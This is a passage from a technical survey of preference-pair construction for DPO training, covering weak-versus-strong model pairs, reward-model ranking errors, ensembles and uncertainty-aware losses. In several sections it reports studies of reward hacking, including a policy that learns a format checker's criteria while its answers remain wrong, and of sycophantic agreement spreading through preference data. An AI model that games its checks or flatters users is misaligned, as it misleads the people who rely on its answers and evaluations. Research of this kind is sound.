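Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

A second experiment shows how this can happen. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. The model had learned to add headings rather than to write three of them. This is a risk with such pairs because they contain no signal for when to stop.

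The largest test replaced Tülu 3's preference data. The original responses came from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o rated them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the 271,000 prompts but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from a smaller one in the same family. The table gives results for Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
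|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 32.8 |

Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the model it helped to train. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of these pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9, so correcting the labels brought no benefit.

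Geng and colleagues then tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the gap in GPT-4o's ratings widened to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen response helped when its source was weaker than the model being trained, but made little difference otherwise.

They also prove a version of the result for linear classifiers. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, with parameters $\theta_c$, to those of a weaker teacher, with parameters $\theta_r$. On average, each update moves the student in the direction

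$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.$$

Errors that the teachers share cancel out. The remaining errors do harm mainly if they align with the student's own, which is unlikely in many dimensions if the errors are random. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% improve a student that is 80% accurate. Training has to stop before the student moves too far and takes on the teachers' remaining errors.

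### Pairs from a large and a small model

*Olmo 3* (2025) used this method, taking chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, without a reward model. The Instruct version added pairs judged by a GPT model. Larger models tend to write longer answers, so *Olmo 3* limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in the chat data. The work is evidence that pairs can work without a ranking, but not that weak chosen responses are enough, since Qwen3 32B is far larger than the 7B Olmo model.

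The *Instella-MoE* developers reused the Olmo 3 pairs for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO at first made the model less accurate because of a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly over the subnetworks. The top subnetwork changed for 54% of tokens during DPO with this mechanism on, and for 5% with it off. DPO improved the model's responses once the developers switched the mechanism off, so poor results are not always caused by the pairs.

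Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found a problem with the pairs themselves. Two fixed models differ in style as well as quality. If the larger model uses bullet points in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, a classifier that looks only at bullet points identifies the chosen response with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

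With shares of 70% and 30%, the accuracy is 70%, and collecting more pairs does not reduce it. DPO can therefore lower its loss by learning the larger model's formatting.

Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on the same prompts with different sets of responses. Pairs from many models, ranked by a judge, raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while pairs from two fixed models lowered it by 0.1 on average. They also trained six other models on responses from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, and three of them got worse. Using responses from more models, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss in most cases.

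Geng and colleagues found the opposite with the larger OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which improved from 50.0 to 55.0 on two-model pairs and to 54.8 on the original judged pairs. The studies used different generators and students, so the reason they disagree is unclear. Such pairs may also transfer unwanted traits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models can pick up a habit of agreeing with users from preference data on neutral subjects.

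Sampling both responses from one policy avoids this bias. Bullet points are then equally likely to appear in either response before the ranking, so they predict the label only if the reward model favours them or they correlate with quality.

### Whether the two findings conflict

According to the formula for $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$, a trained policy can be better than the chosen responses it learned from. Suppose every response is either good or bad. The reference policy gives a good response 70% of the time, the source of the chosen responses 60%, and the source of the rejected ones 40%. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is then 1.5 for good responses and 0.67 for bad ones. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives a good response 84% of the time, although both sources are worse than the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so more than 99.9% of the time.

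If the rejected responses came from the reference policy instead, the same chosen responses would make the policy worse. With $\beta = 1$, it would fall to 60%, the level of the chosen responses. The limit that *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes therefore applies when the rejected responses are as good as the model's own. Weak chosen responses can help only if the rejected ones are even weaker.

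The same paper proves that DPO cannot raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the data. This result holds only if training on one response leaves the probabilities of all others unchanged. But responses share parameters in a real network, and the bold-heading experiment shows how far the effect of a pair can spread.

The experiments are also more alike than they look. Both groups started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Training it on pairs of the best and worst responses gave a win rate of 36.5%, and Geng and colleagues report 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2 with chosen responses from a 3B model, though they used many more prompts. In the controlled runs, widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses had only a small effect, which fits Geng and colleagues' finding that gains level off once the gap is large enough.

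They still disagree about whether better chosen responses help once the gap is wide and the chosen responses match the model's own level. This may be partly because they used different measures. The quality of the chosen response had its largest effect on AlpacaEval, while Geng and colleagues based their conclusion on an average of 11 benchmarks. For pairs from a candidate pool, it is sensible to secure a clear gap first and then put any remaining effort into improving the chosen response.

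### When both responses become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on a ratio, so it can improve while both responses become less probable. Suppose both start at 1%, then the chosen response falls to 0.8% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The ratio of chosen to rejected has risen eightfold, and 1.1 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that nobody compared. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that a policy can therefore shift every pair in the preferred direction without writing better responses.

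The gradient shows when this happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, which changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

$$\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l \quad\text{(chosen)}, \qquad g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2 \quad\text{(rejected)}.$$

The chosen response becomes less likely if $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, and the rejected one then falls even further. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. For example, if the chosen and rejected gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, the chosen response changes by −0.2 and the rejected one by −2.8. If the cosine is 0.4, the chosen response rises by 0.2.

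The risk is therefore greatest for pairs whose two responses have much in common, especially if the rejected response is longer or less likely under the policy, since both tend to make its gradient larger. Other pairs in the same batch can add to a single pair's effect or cancel it.

Whether the fall in probability does harm depends on which responses become more likely instead. Geng and colleagues tested 21 pairings, and only two made the model worse. In those two, the chosen response came from Qwen 2.5 72B and the rejected one from the 32B or 14B model, and both responses became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour even if the pair is labelled correctly.

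### Selecting pairs by their effect on the objective

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, ask which pair would most improve the quantity the developer cares about. Let $f(\theta)$ be the average utility of the policy's responses, where $q(y)$ is the utility of one response, and let $d$ be the direction of the DPO update. They prove that a step of size $\eta$ does not reduce $f$ if

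$$\nabla f(\theta)\cdot d \ge \gamma > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \eta \le \frac{\gamma}{L\lVert d\rVert^2},$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient of $f$ can change. In words, the update must point towards higher utility and the step must be small.

A developer cannot easily check this condition, because computing the true gradient would take an average over all possible responses. Jin and colleagues estimate it from the two responses in the pair. They also assume that the responses' gradients are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, which leaves a simple score for each candidate pair:

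$$\sigma(-\hat z)\,\big(q(y_w) - q(y_l)\big).$$

Here $\hat z$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. At the start of training, $\hat z$ is zero for every pair, so the rule is the same as max–min pairing by utility. Later, it skips pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin. If the policy had an implicit gap of 3 for A over H in the earlier example and none for A over G, the first pair would score 0.24 and the second 1.45, so the rule would pick A over G.

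The guarantee does not extend to this rule, because the gradient estimate is unbiased for two independent samples but not for a pair the developer picked from a pool. The assumptions about the gradients also exclude pairs where training makes both responses less likely.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to imitate individual users' writing, with 10 candidates per prompt. The utility was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the text the user wrote. On news headlines, the full rule reached a ROUGE-1 score of 0.264, selection by utility alone 0.251, and selection by implicit reward 0.196. On paper abstracts, the full rule and utility alone both scored 0.448. Most of the gain therefore came from using the utility. The comparison favours the rules that use it, because Jin and colleagues used ROUGE both to select pairs and to judge results.

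### Losses that use the size of the gap

Instead of selecting pairs by their gap, a developer can put the gap into the loss. Write $u$ for the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and $s$ for the gap between their scores. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(u - \alpha f(s)\big),$$

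where $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset. With $\alpha = 0$ this is DPO. They mostly use $f(s) = \log s$. The table shows the weights of two pairs from the earlier example in the first update, with $\alpha = 1$.

| Pair | Score gap | DPO | Offset equal to the gap | Offset equal to the log of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over H | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
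| C over D | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

The offset gives clear preferences more weight than doubtful ones. But the loss keeps falling as $u$ grows, so the policy can still exaggerate a small difference.

The offset helped most when there was little data. In a test on reducing toxic text with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO had almost no effect, while the offset version cut toxicity nearly in half. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods were closer. For summaries, GPT-4 preferred the offset version's output in 48% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature. Each figure is based on 100 prompts, so only the highest is clearly above 50%.

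Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, derive two losses for pairs that come with ratings:

$$\text{RDPO: } -\log\sigma(u - ks), \qquad \text{ML-RDPO: } -\log\sigma(u) + \frac{(s-u)^2}{2v}.$$

RDPO has the same form as the offset loss, with $k$ reflecting how much the developer trusts the ratings. ML-RDPO adds a squared penalty to DPO that preserves the size of the gap, and a smaller $v$ means more trust. With $v = 0.01$, the value used in the experiments, the loss for C over D is lowest at an implicit gap of about 0.20. ML-RDPO can also use pairs without ratings by dropping the penalty, and it beat DPO on Mistral-7B even when only half the pairs had ratings.

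In theory, accurate ratings reduce the amount of data needed. The known error bounds for DPO grow exponentially with the range of the rewards, while the bound for ML-RDPO grows only polynomially if the ratings have little noise. Across three models and two benchmarks, RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six comparisons and came second or third in the others.

To test how RDPO handles wrong ratings, Viano and colleagues swapped the two ratings in 10% and then 30% of the pairs. RDPO quickly got worse with $k = 4$ but barely changed with $k = 1$. Random noise in the ratings had a similar effect. They prove that a suitable $k$ always keeps RDPO's error bound at least as good as DPO's, but using the theory to find that $k$ requires knowing how accurate the ratings are.

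The swaps left the labels intact, so they tested a milder problem than a real ranking error. When one reward model supplies both the label and the score, a ranking error makes both wrong. If the model scores the worse response 3 points higher, DPO gives the mislabelled pair a weight of 0.50 in the first update. Adding an offset equal to the score gap raises that weight to 0.95.

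## Errors in the reward model's ranking

A reward model's score is partly a measure of quality and partly error. Either can push a response to the top of a ranking, so the top response is usually better than average but not as good as it looks. This effect is known as the winner's curse, and Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. Suppose that true quality varies between the responses to a prompt with a standard deviation of $s$, that the errors vary with a standard deviation of $e$, and that both are normally distributed and independent. On average, the top response's true advantage over the mean is then only a fraction

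$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

of its apparent advantage. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt doesn't count, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

If quality and error have equal spread, the fraction is one half. The table shows the effect on max–min pairing, in standard deviations of true quality.

| Candidates | Apparent advantage of the top response | True advantage | Pairs labelled the wrong way round |
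|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 25% |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4% |
| 200 | 3.9 | 1.9 | Under 0.1% |

The same happens at the bottom of the ranking. The worst of eight scores 2.0 standard deviations below average but is truly 1.0 below, so the score gap between best and worst is about twice the true gap. The labels still become more reliable in larger pools, because the true gap grows too. Normally distributed random errors therefore cannot explain why Xiao and colleagues got worse policies from very large pools. If a developer paired the best of eight with the second best instead of the worst, about 36% of the labels would be wrong.

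Hu and Tang tested the formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best on a small test. With 16 test items, the winner's true advantage was between 1% and 51% of the measured advantage. Across tests of 8 to 256 items, the formula's prediction of this fraction was off by 0.06 on average. A developer can estimate the fraction for reward models from the correlation between two models' scores for responses to the same prompt. This works if the two models have independent errors of equal size. If they share errors, the correlation makes the scores look more reliable than they are.

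### When a larger pool gives a worse chosen response

Over-optimisation of a reward model, also called reward hacking, occurs when more selection or training raises the score but lowers true quality. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies this in best-of-N sampling, which max–min pairing also uses to pick the chosen response. The paper assumes that true quality has an upper limit and that the reward model's errors do not depend on true quality.

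Whether a larger pool improves the quality of the top-scoring response depends on how common very large errors are. If errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that an extreme score still indicates high quality, and a larger pool keeps helping. Very large errors are more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, where one can be enough to explain a top score, so the quality of the selected response eventually falls back to the average as the pool grows. Quality can fall below the average if errors vary most for bad responses, even when the errors are normally distributed.

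Accuracy averaged over all responses can miss this problem. With 64 candidates, half of the selected responses come from about the top 1% of the score distribution, which has little influence on the average. Gui, Shao and colleagues therefore examined the top of the ranking separately, using 13 public reward models and five tasks with checkable answers, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all on the programming test MBPP+, the top eighth of the ranking contained a smaller share of correct responses than the whole pool. Selecting from 32 programs by InternLM2-7B's scores gave a share of correct programs 17 percentage points lower than selecting at random. Max–min pairing with this model would often mark a faulty program as chosen.

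To check for this, a developer needs responses that people or automatic tests have graded. The developer ranks them with the reward model and compares the quality of the top eighth with that of the whole pool. If the top is worse, the developer can use half of the prompts to choose a smaller pool size and the other half to confirm that it helps. This check predicted almost perfectly where a smaller pool would help, but so did the reward model's ordinary accuracy on the same task, about as well. For preference pairs, the bottom of the ranking needs the same check because it supplies the rejected responses.

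Passing the check with 32 candidates does not guarantee passing it with 200. A pool size that is safe for selection may also be unsafe for training, because with $\beta$ below 1, DPO on best-of-N pairs has a more selective target distribution than best-of-N itself, as the earlier derivation showed.

Accuracy checks can also mislead when training runs for several rounds. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) describes a case in which a response to a school mathematics problem counted as successful if it gave the right answer in the right format. One model scored only the format. After DPO, the share of successful responses rose from 30% to 65%, but the probability that this model scored a successful response above a failed one fell from 92% to 51%, close to chance.

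The policy had learned the format, so 96% of the remaining failures were correctly formatted but had the wrong answer. Even a perfect format checker would have reached only 52%, and the format model itself had not become worse. In a separate test, Cieślak and Łubiński retrained a similar checker on the improved policy's responses, labelled by overall success, and it became worse at detecting the failures it was meant to catch. Using the correct labels for the checker's own task and adding older failures to the data prevented this.

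### Length and style biases

Random errors differ from prompt to prompt and partly cancel out over a large dataset, but a bias, such as a preference for long answers, pushes the labels in the same direction for every prompt.

Selection makes such a bias stronger. Suppose length is unrelated to quality, but a bias towards length adds as much variation to the scores as quality does. With two candidates per prompt, the chosen response is the longer one in 75% of pairs. With max–min pairing and eight candidates, this rises to 96%. If responses average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 60, the chosen ones then average about 360 tokens and the rejected ones about 240. If the bias is half as strong, the chosen response is still longer in about 83% of pairs.

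Reward models also make errors when ranking responses by how well their style suits the prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 sets of four responses that differed in features such as formality, length and technical detail. Each response had a prompt written to make it the best of the four. For example, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation suitable for teenagers. The highest accuracy on pairs was 70.0%, where guessing would give 50%, and the highest accuracy at picking the right response from all four was 49.3%, where guessing would give 25%.

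The table lists signs of each type of error in a set of pairs and ways to test for it.

| Error | Sign in the pairs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Many labels flip when another reward model scores the pairs | Rescore a sample with a model trained on different data |
| Failure at the top of the ranking | Chosen responses stop improving, or get worse, as the pool grows | Grade the top-ranked responses and compare them with the whole pool |
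| Length bias | The chosen response is longer in far more than half of the pairs | On human-labelled pairs, compare the reward model's accuracy when people preferred the shorter response and when they preferred the longer one |
| Style bias | Headings, bullet points or formal wording predict the label | Reformat responses without changing their content and score them again |
| Bias towards agreement | The chosen response usually shares the user's stated opinion | Reverse the opinion in the prompt and see whether the preferred response changes |

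A sign alone does not prove a bias. Longer answers are sometimes better because they are more complete, so removing every difference in length could also remove some real differences in quality. The tests in the last column give stronger evidence because they either compare the scores with human judgements or change one feature while keeping the rest fixed.

### Cautious selection

If several reward models score each response, their disagreement shows which scores to distrust. Cautious selection makes a response earn its place in the pair even if its score is somewhat wrong. Write $m(y)$ for the average score of a response, $u(y)$ for the standard deviation between models and $k$ for a multiplier that the developer sets. The pair is then

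$$y_w = \arg\max_y\,\big[m(y) - k\,u(y)\big], \qquad y_l = \arg\min_y\,\big[m(y) + k\,u(y)\big].$$

In the eight-response example with $k = 1$, A's score falls from 2.4 to 0.9 because its standard deviation is 1.5. B's score falls only from 1.9 to 1.6, so B replaces A as the chosen response. H remains the rejected response because its score rises only from −2.6 to −2.2. The gap in unadjusted scores between the chosen and rejected responses is now 4.5 instead of 5.0.

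The uncertainty must be added to the average when choosing the rejected response, because a response with a low average may be a good one that some of the models misjudged. If H were not in the pool and $k$ were 2, subtracting the uncertainty would put F at −1.6 and G at −1.1, so F would be rejected although its average is higher. Adding it would put F at 2.0 and G at 0.1, so G would be rejected.

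B ranks above A at any multiplier above 0.42. The right multiplier depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. With five models and independent errors, the standard error of A's average is $1.5/\sqrt{5} = 0.67$. Subtracting one standard error means using a multiplier of 0.45, which is just enough to rank B above A. If the models share errors, the average is less reliable and a larger multiplier is sensible.

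Caution has a cost, because A may really be the best response, and a developer without new labels cannot find out.

### Combining several reward models

A group of reward models that score the same responses is called an ensemble. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, compare three common ways to turn the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ into one number:

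$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^K r_i, \qquad \text{minimum: } \min_i r_i, \qquad \text{mean minus variance: } \bar r - \lambda v.$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the scores and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are special cases or approximations of one formula. Imagine an opponent who may replace the ensemble's distribution of scores with a less favourable one, but must pay $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence between the two. The worst average reward, including this payment, is

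$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right).$$

The formula approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows, because changing the distribution then carries a larger penalty, and approaches the minimum as $\beta$ goes to zero. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals the mean minus $v/(2\beta)$, which suggests $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ as a default.

Suppose five reward models score A at 3.4, 3.4, 2.9, 2.5 and −0.2. The mean is 2.4 and the standard deviation is 1.5.

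| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Mean minus $v/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.29 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | −0.04 | −8.9 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for DPO, the approximation gives A a reward far below the lowest of its five scores. H would get −3.4, so max–min pairing on these penalised scores would mark A as the rejected response. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is too pessimistic when $\beta$ is small, but still recommend it as a default for small ensembles. They also point out that the penalty's $\beta$ need not equal the training $\beta$. A much larger penalty $\beta$ is safer for picking pairs. The variance is also a rough estimate, with a relative error of about 71% for five models.

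The case for caution in building pairs comes from the winner's curse, since responses with large errors are more likely to be ranked at the top. The unifying account does not prove that caution is right. A related derivation, which averages over the possible rewards instead of guarding against the worst, gives the same formula with the signs reversed, so uncertainty raises the reward.

None of these formulas can detect an error that all the models share. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave clearly different scores to the same factual answer about who created Superman. Since the data and settings were the same, these differences come from chance in training. If the people who labelled the data favoured long answers, all ten models would probably learn to favour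 them too, and could give a long but poor answer similar scores.

Adding models to an ensemble reduces only the independent part of the error. If the shared and independent parts each have a variance of 1, the average of five models has an error variance of 1.2, and no number of models can bring it below 1. Members are most likely to share errors when they start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same labels. Their disagreement is more informative when they use different pretrained models and labels from different groups of people. Hahami and colleagues note that taking the minimum of the members' scores can do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are correlated.

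Banerjee and colleagues describe a toy problem with three possible responses, in which a policy trained on the estimated rewards alone had a 39% chance of ending up worse than the starting policy. Taking the variances of the estimates into account cut this to 0.15%. They prove that doing so never increases the risk in their model, but the model assumes independent errors with known variances, so the proof doesn't cover the shared biases that an ensemble misses.

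### Uncertainty in the DPO loss

Cautious selection changes which pairs enter the dataset, but DPO does not account for how doubtful each pair is. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* notes that when training runs in rounds and each round uses its starting model as the reference policy, every pair's weight returns to one half at the start of each round.

Xiong and colleagues put the uncertainty into the loss. They replace the reward $r(x,y)$ in the training objective with $r(x,y) - \Gamma(x,y)$, where $\Gamma$ is the uncertainty of the reward. Solving for the reward as in the derivation of DPO gives the implicit reward plus $\Gamma$, and the loss becomes

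$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \Gamma(x,y_w) - \Gamma(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

A pair with an uncertain chosen response now has less influence. If $\Gamma$ is the standard deviation in the example, A over H has a weight of 0.25 in the first update instead of 0.50, while B over H has a weight of 0.52. However, the two uncertainties can cancel. If both responses had a standard deviation of 1.5, the pair would keep its full weight of 0.50.

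*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss and tests two alternatives. The first adds the two uncertainties instead of subtracting them, which is closest to cautious selection and would give A over H a weight of 0.13. The second multiplies each implicit reward by a factor that grows with the response's uncertainty, so a smaller change in the policy is enough to satisfy the loss.

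They trained GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, on human-labelled dialogues and used five reward models to estimate the uncertainties. The table gives average rewards on 500 test prompts for the middle penalty strength, each with a standard error of about 0.011.

| Loss | Average reward |
|---|---|
| DPO | −0.001 |
| Difference of uncertainties | 0.021 |
| Sum of uncertainties | 0.042 |
| Multiplied implicit rewards | 0.099 |

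The version with the difference scored about the same as DPO, and the multiplied version scored clearly higher. On the 50 prompts with the most uncertain responses, however, the version with the sum scored lower than DPO at every penalty strength. The scores come from reward models with 67% accuracy on human labels, so the test is weak evidence about what people would prefer.

More recent losses combine uncertainty with other changes. *TUR-DPO* (2026) includes an uncertainty penalty in its margin and gives each pair its own weight. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) divides the gap in the loss by a learned estimate of how noisy the preferences are for each prompt. Its best version also subtracts a margin for the strength of the preference and adjusts each implicit reward for length. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this version won 68.0% and 65.3% of comparisons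 with DPO on two sets of prompts, as judged by a reward model, and its responses were shorter on average. Because this version combines three changes, the contribution of the uncertainty estimate is unclear.

### Good scores can build poor pairs

A score can be good at picking the best response and still produce poor training data. Cieślak and Łubiński show this with a language model that writes engine designs. Each design had to be feasible and meet a mass target, and a separate score predicted each property. They ranked the designs in two ways. The "gate" applies a feasibility threshold and then ranks by mass, while the alternative adds the two scores, with a weight $w$ on feasibility.

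With $w = 0.005$, the combined score was almost as good as the gate at choosing one design from a pool, achieving 88% of the possible improvement over a random choice compared with 92% for the gate. Cieślak and Łubiński then used each ranking to build 4,000 pairs from the same pool of designs and trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on them with DPO. The contrasts in the table are average differences between the chosen and rejected designs, and the last column uses the gate to pick one of 16 designs.

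| Ranking | Pairs shared with the gate | Feasibility contrast | Mass contrast | Single design meets both targets | Picked design meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 100% | 0.48 | 0.63 | 31.1% | 75.8% |
| $w = 1$ | 9.9% | 0.64 | 0.11 | 13.4% | 59.6% |
| $w = 0.1$ | 15.0% | 0.48 | 0.52 | 31.2% | 77.0% |
| $w = 0.005$ | 21.0% | 0.13 | 0.82 | 25.8% | 57.1% |

Choosing a design uses only the top of the ranking, but a preference pair also needs a rejected response. With $w = 0.005$, the chosen and rejected designs differed mainly in mass, so the pairs contained little information about feasibility. With $w = 0.1$, the designs differed in both mass and feasibility, and the policy performed as well as it did with the gate.

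The scores reach DPO only through the pairs. If a pairing rule uses ranks alone, as max–min pairing does, any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the training data the same. Cieślak and Łubiński prove that two equally large sets of pairs that share a fraction $o$ of their pairs have similar objectives when $o$ is close to 1:

$$|\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2| \le \beta R\,(1 - o), \qquad \lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_1 - \nabla\mathcal{L}_2\rVert \le 2G\,(1 - o).$$

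Here $\beta R$ is the largest implicit reward gap in any pair, and $G$ is the largest gradient that one pair can produce. If the implicit gaps stay below 2 and the sets share 95% of their pairs, the two losses differ by at most 0.1. The difference between the trained policies can grow with every step, so the bounds constrain the final result only weakly unless the overlap is very high.

A low overlap does not show that the second set is worse, since the pairs for $w = 0.1$ shared only 15% with the gate's and trained an equally good policy. In further tests with programs that process heart signals, all three rankings that shared at least 79% of their pairs with the gate came within 0.7 percentage points of its result. Only one of these three tests was informative, because in the other two the gate did no better than a single fixed program. A preregistered criterion for choosing $w$ failed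 to match the gate for any of the three models tested.

Measuring how often the ordinary and cautious rules pick the same pair takes no training, so a developer can do it before adopting cautious selection. If the rules agree on 98% of prompts, the change will probably make little difference. If they agree on only half, the developer has to train a model on each set to find out which is better.

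## Choosing comparisons to label by their uncertainty

Cautious selection avoids responses with uncertain reward scores because nobody will check them. If a labeller will judge the pairs, the developer has reason to choose these responses instead, because labelling them can provide the most information.

### Close scores and uncertain differences

The outcome of a comparison can be hard to predict for two reasons. One is that the responses are about equally good. In the eight-response example, C and D score 1.1 and 0.9, and both scores vary little between the reward models. If the scores are right, labellers will split almost evenly, and further verdicts will confirm this. The other reason is uncertainty about how good a response is. A's score varies widely between the reward models, and verdicts on comparisons that include A can reduce this uncertainty.

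If the errors in the scores are independent, the standard deviation of a score gap is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard deviations. For C and D this gives $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.5$. Of the 28 gaps, the least certain is between A and F, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 0.9^2} = 1.75$. Max–min pairing picks A and H, and cautious selection picks B and H, so neither would send A and F to a labeller.

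Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, give a measure that separates the two reasons. The expected information from a verdict $v$ is

$$H\big[\,\mathbb{E}_r\, P(v \mid r)\,\big] - \mathbb{E}_r\, H\big[P(v \mid r)\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome, and the averages run over the rewards that are still plausible. The first term is large whenever the outcome is hard to predict. The second subtracts the part of the unpredictability that would remain even if the rewards were known. The table applies the formula to five pairs, assuming normally distributed errors.

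| Pair | Score gap | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that the higher-scoring response wins | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 1.53 | 59% | 0.24 bits |
| A and F | 2.2 | 1.75 | 81% | 0.20 bits |
| C and D | 0.2 | 0.50 | 55% | 0.04 bits |
| A and H | 5.0 | 1.55 | 98% | 0.03 bits |
| B and H | 4.5 | 0.50 | 99% | Under 0.01 bits |

A rule that selects the pair with a prediction closest to 50% would pick C and D, although labelling that pair is only about one-sixth as useful as labelling A and B. Houlsby and colleagues note that such rules can repeatedly select pairs that are nearly tied or have especially noisy labels.

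The uncertainty of a gap is a good but imperfect guide to which pair to label. A verdict on A and B gives slightly more information than one on A and F, because A will probably beat F anyway. A and H are an extreme case. Their gap is about as uncertain as the gap between A and B, but A wins at nearly every plausible value.

The assumption of independent errors can fail because some reward models give higher scores than others to every response to a prompt. This inflates the standard deviation of each score without making the gap between any two responses less certain. A developer with access to the individual models' scores should therefore compute the gap for each model and take the standard deviation of those gaps.

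### The uncertainty of a reward difference

Training several reward models is one way to identify which reward gaps are uncertain. If the reward is linear, the collected comparisons are enough to compute this uncertainty. Suppose a fixed language model maps each prompt and response to a feature vector $\psi(x,y)$, and the reward is $r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \psi(x,y)$ with unknown weights $\theta$. In practice, the features are usually the output of a network's second-to-last layer. The reward difference between two responses is then $z \cdot \theta$, where $z = \psi(x,y_1) - \psi(x,y_2)$ is the feature difference.

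The derivation is easiest if each comparison $i$ measures the reward difference directly, with random noise $e_i$ of variance 1. The least-squares estimate of the weights then has the error

$$\hat\theta - \theta = V^{-1}\sum_i z_i e_i, \qquad V = \sum_i z_i z_i^\top.$$

The data matrix $V$ records how much the comparisons so far have covered each direction in feature space. Since the noise terms are independent, the covariance of this error is $V^{-1} V V^{-1} = V^{-1}$. The estimated reward difference for a new pair therefore has the standard error

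$$\lVert z \rVert_{V^{-1}} = \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}.$$

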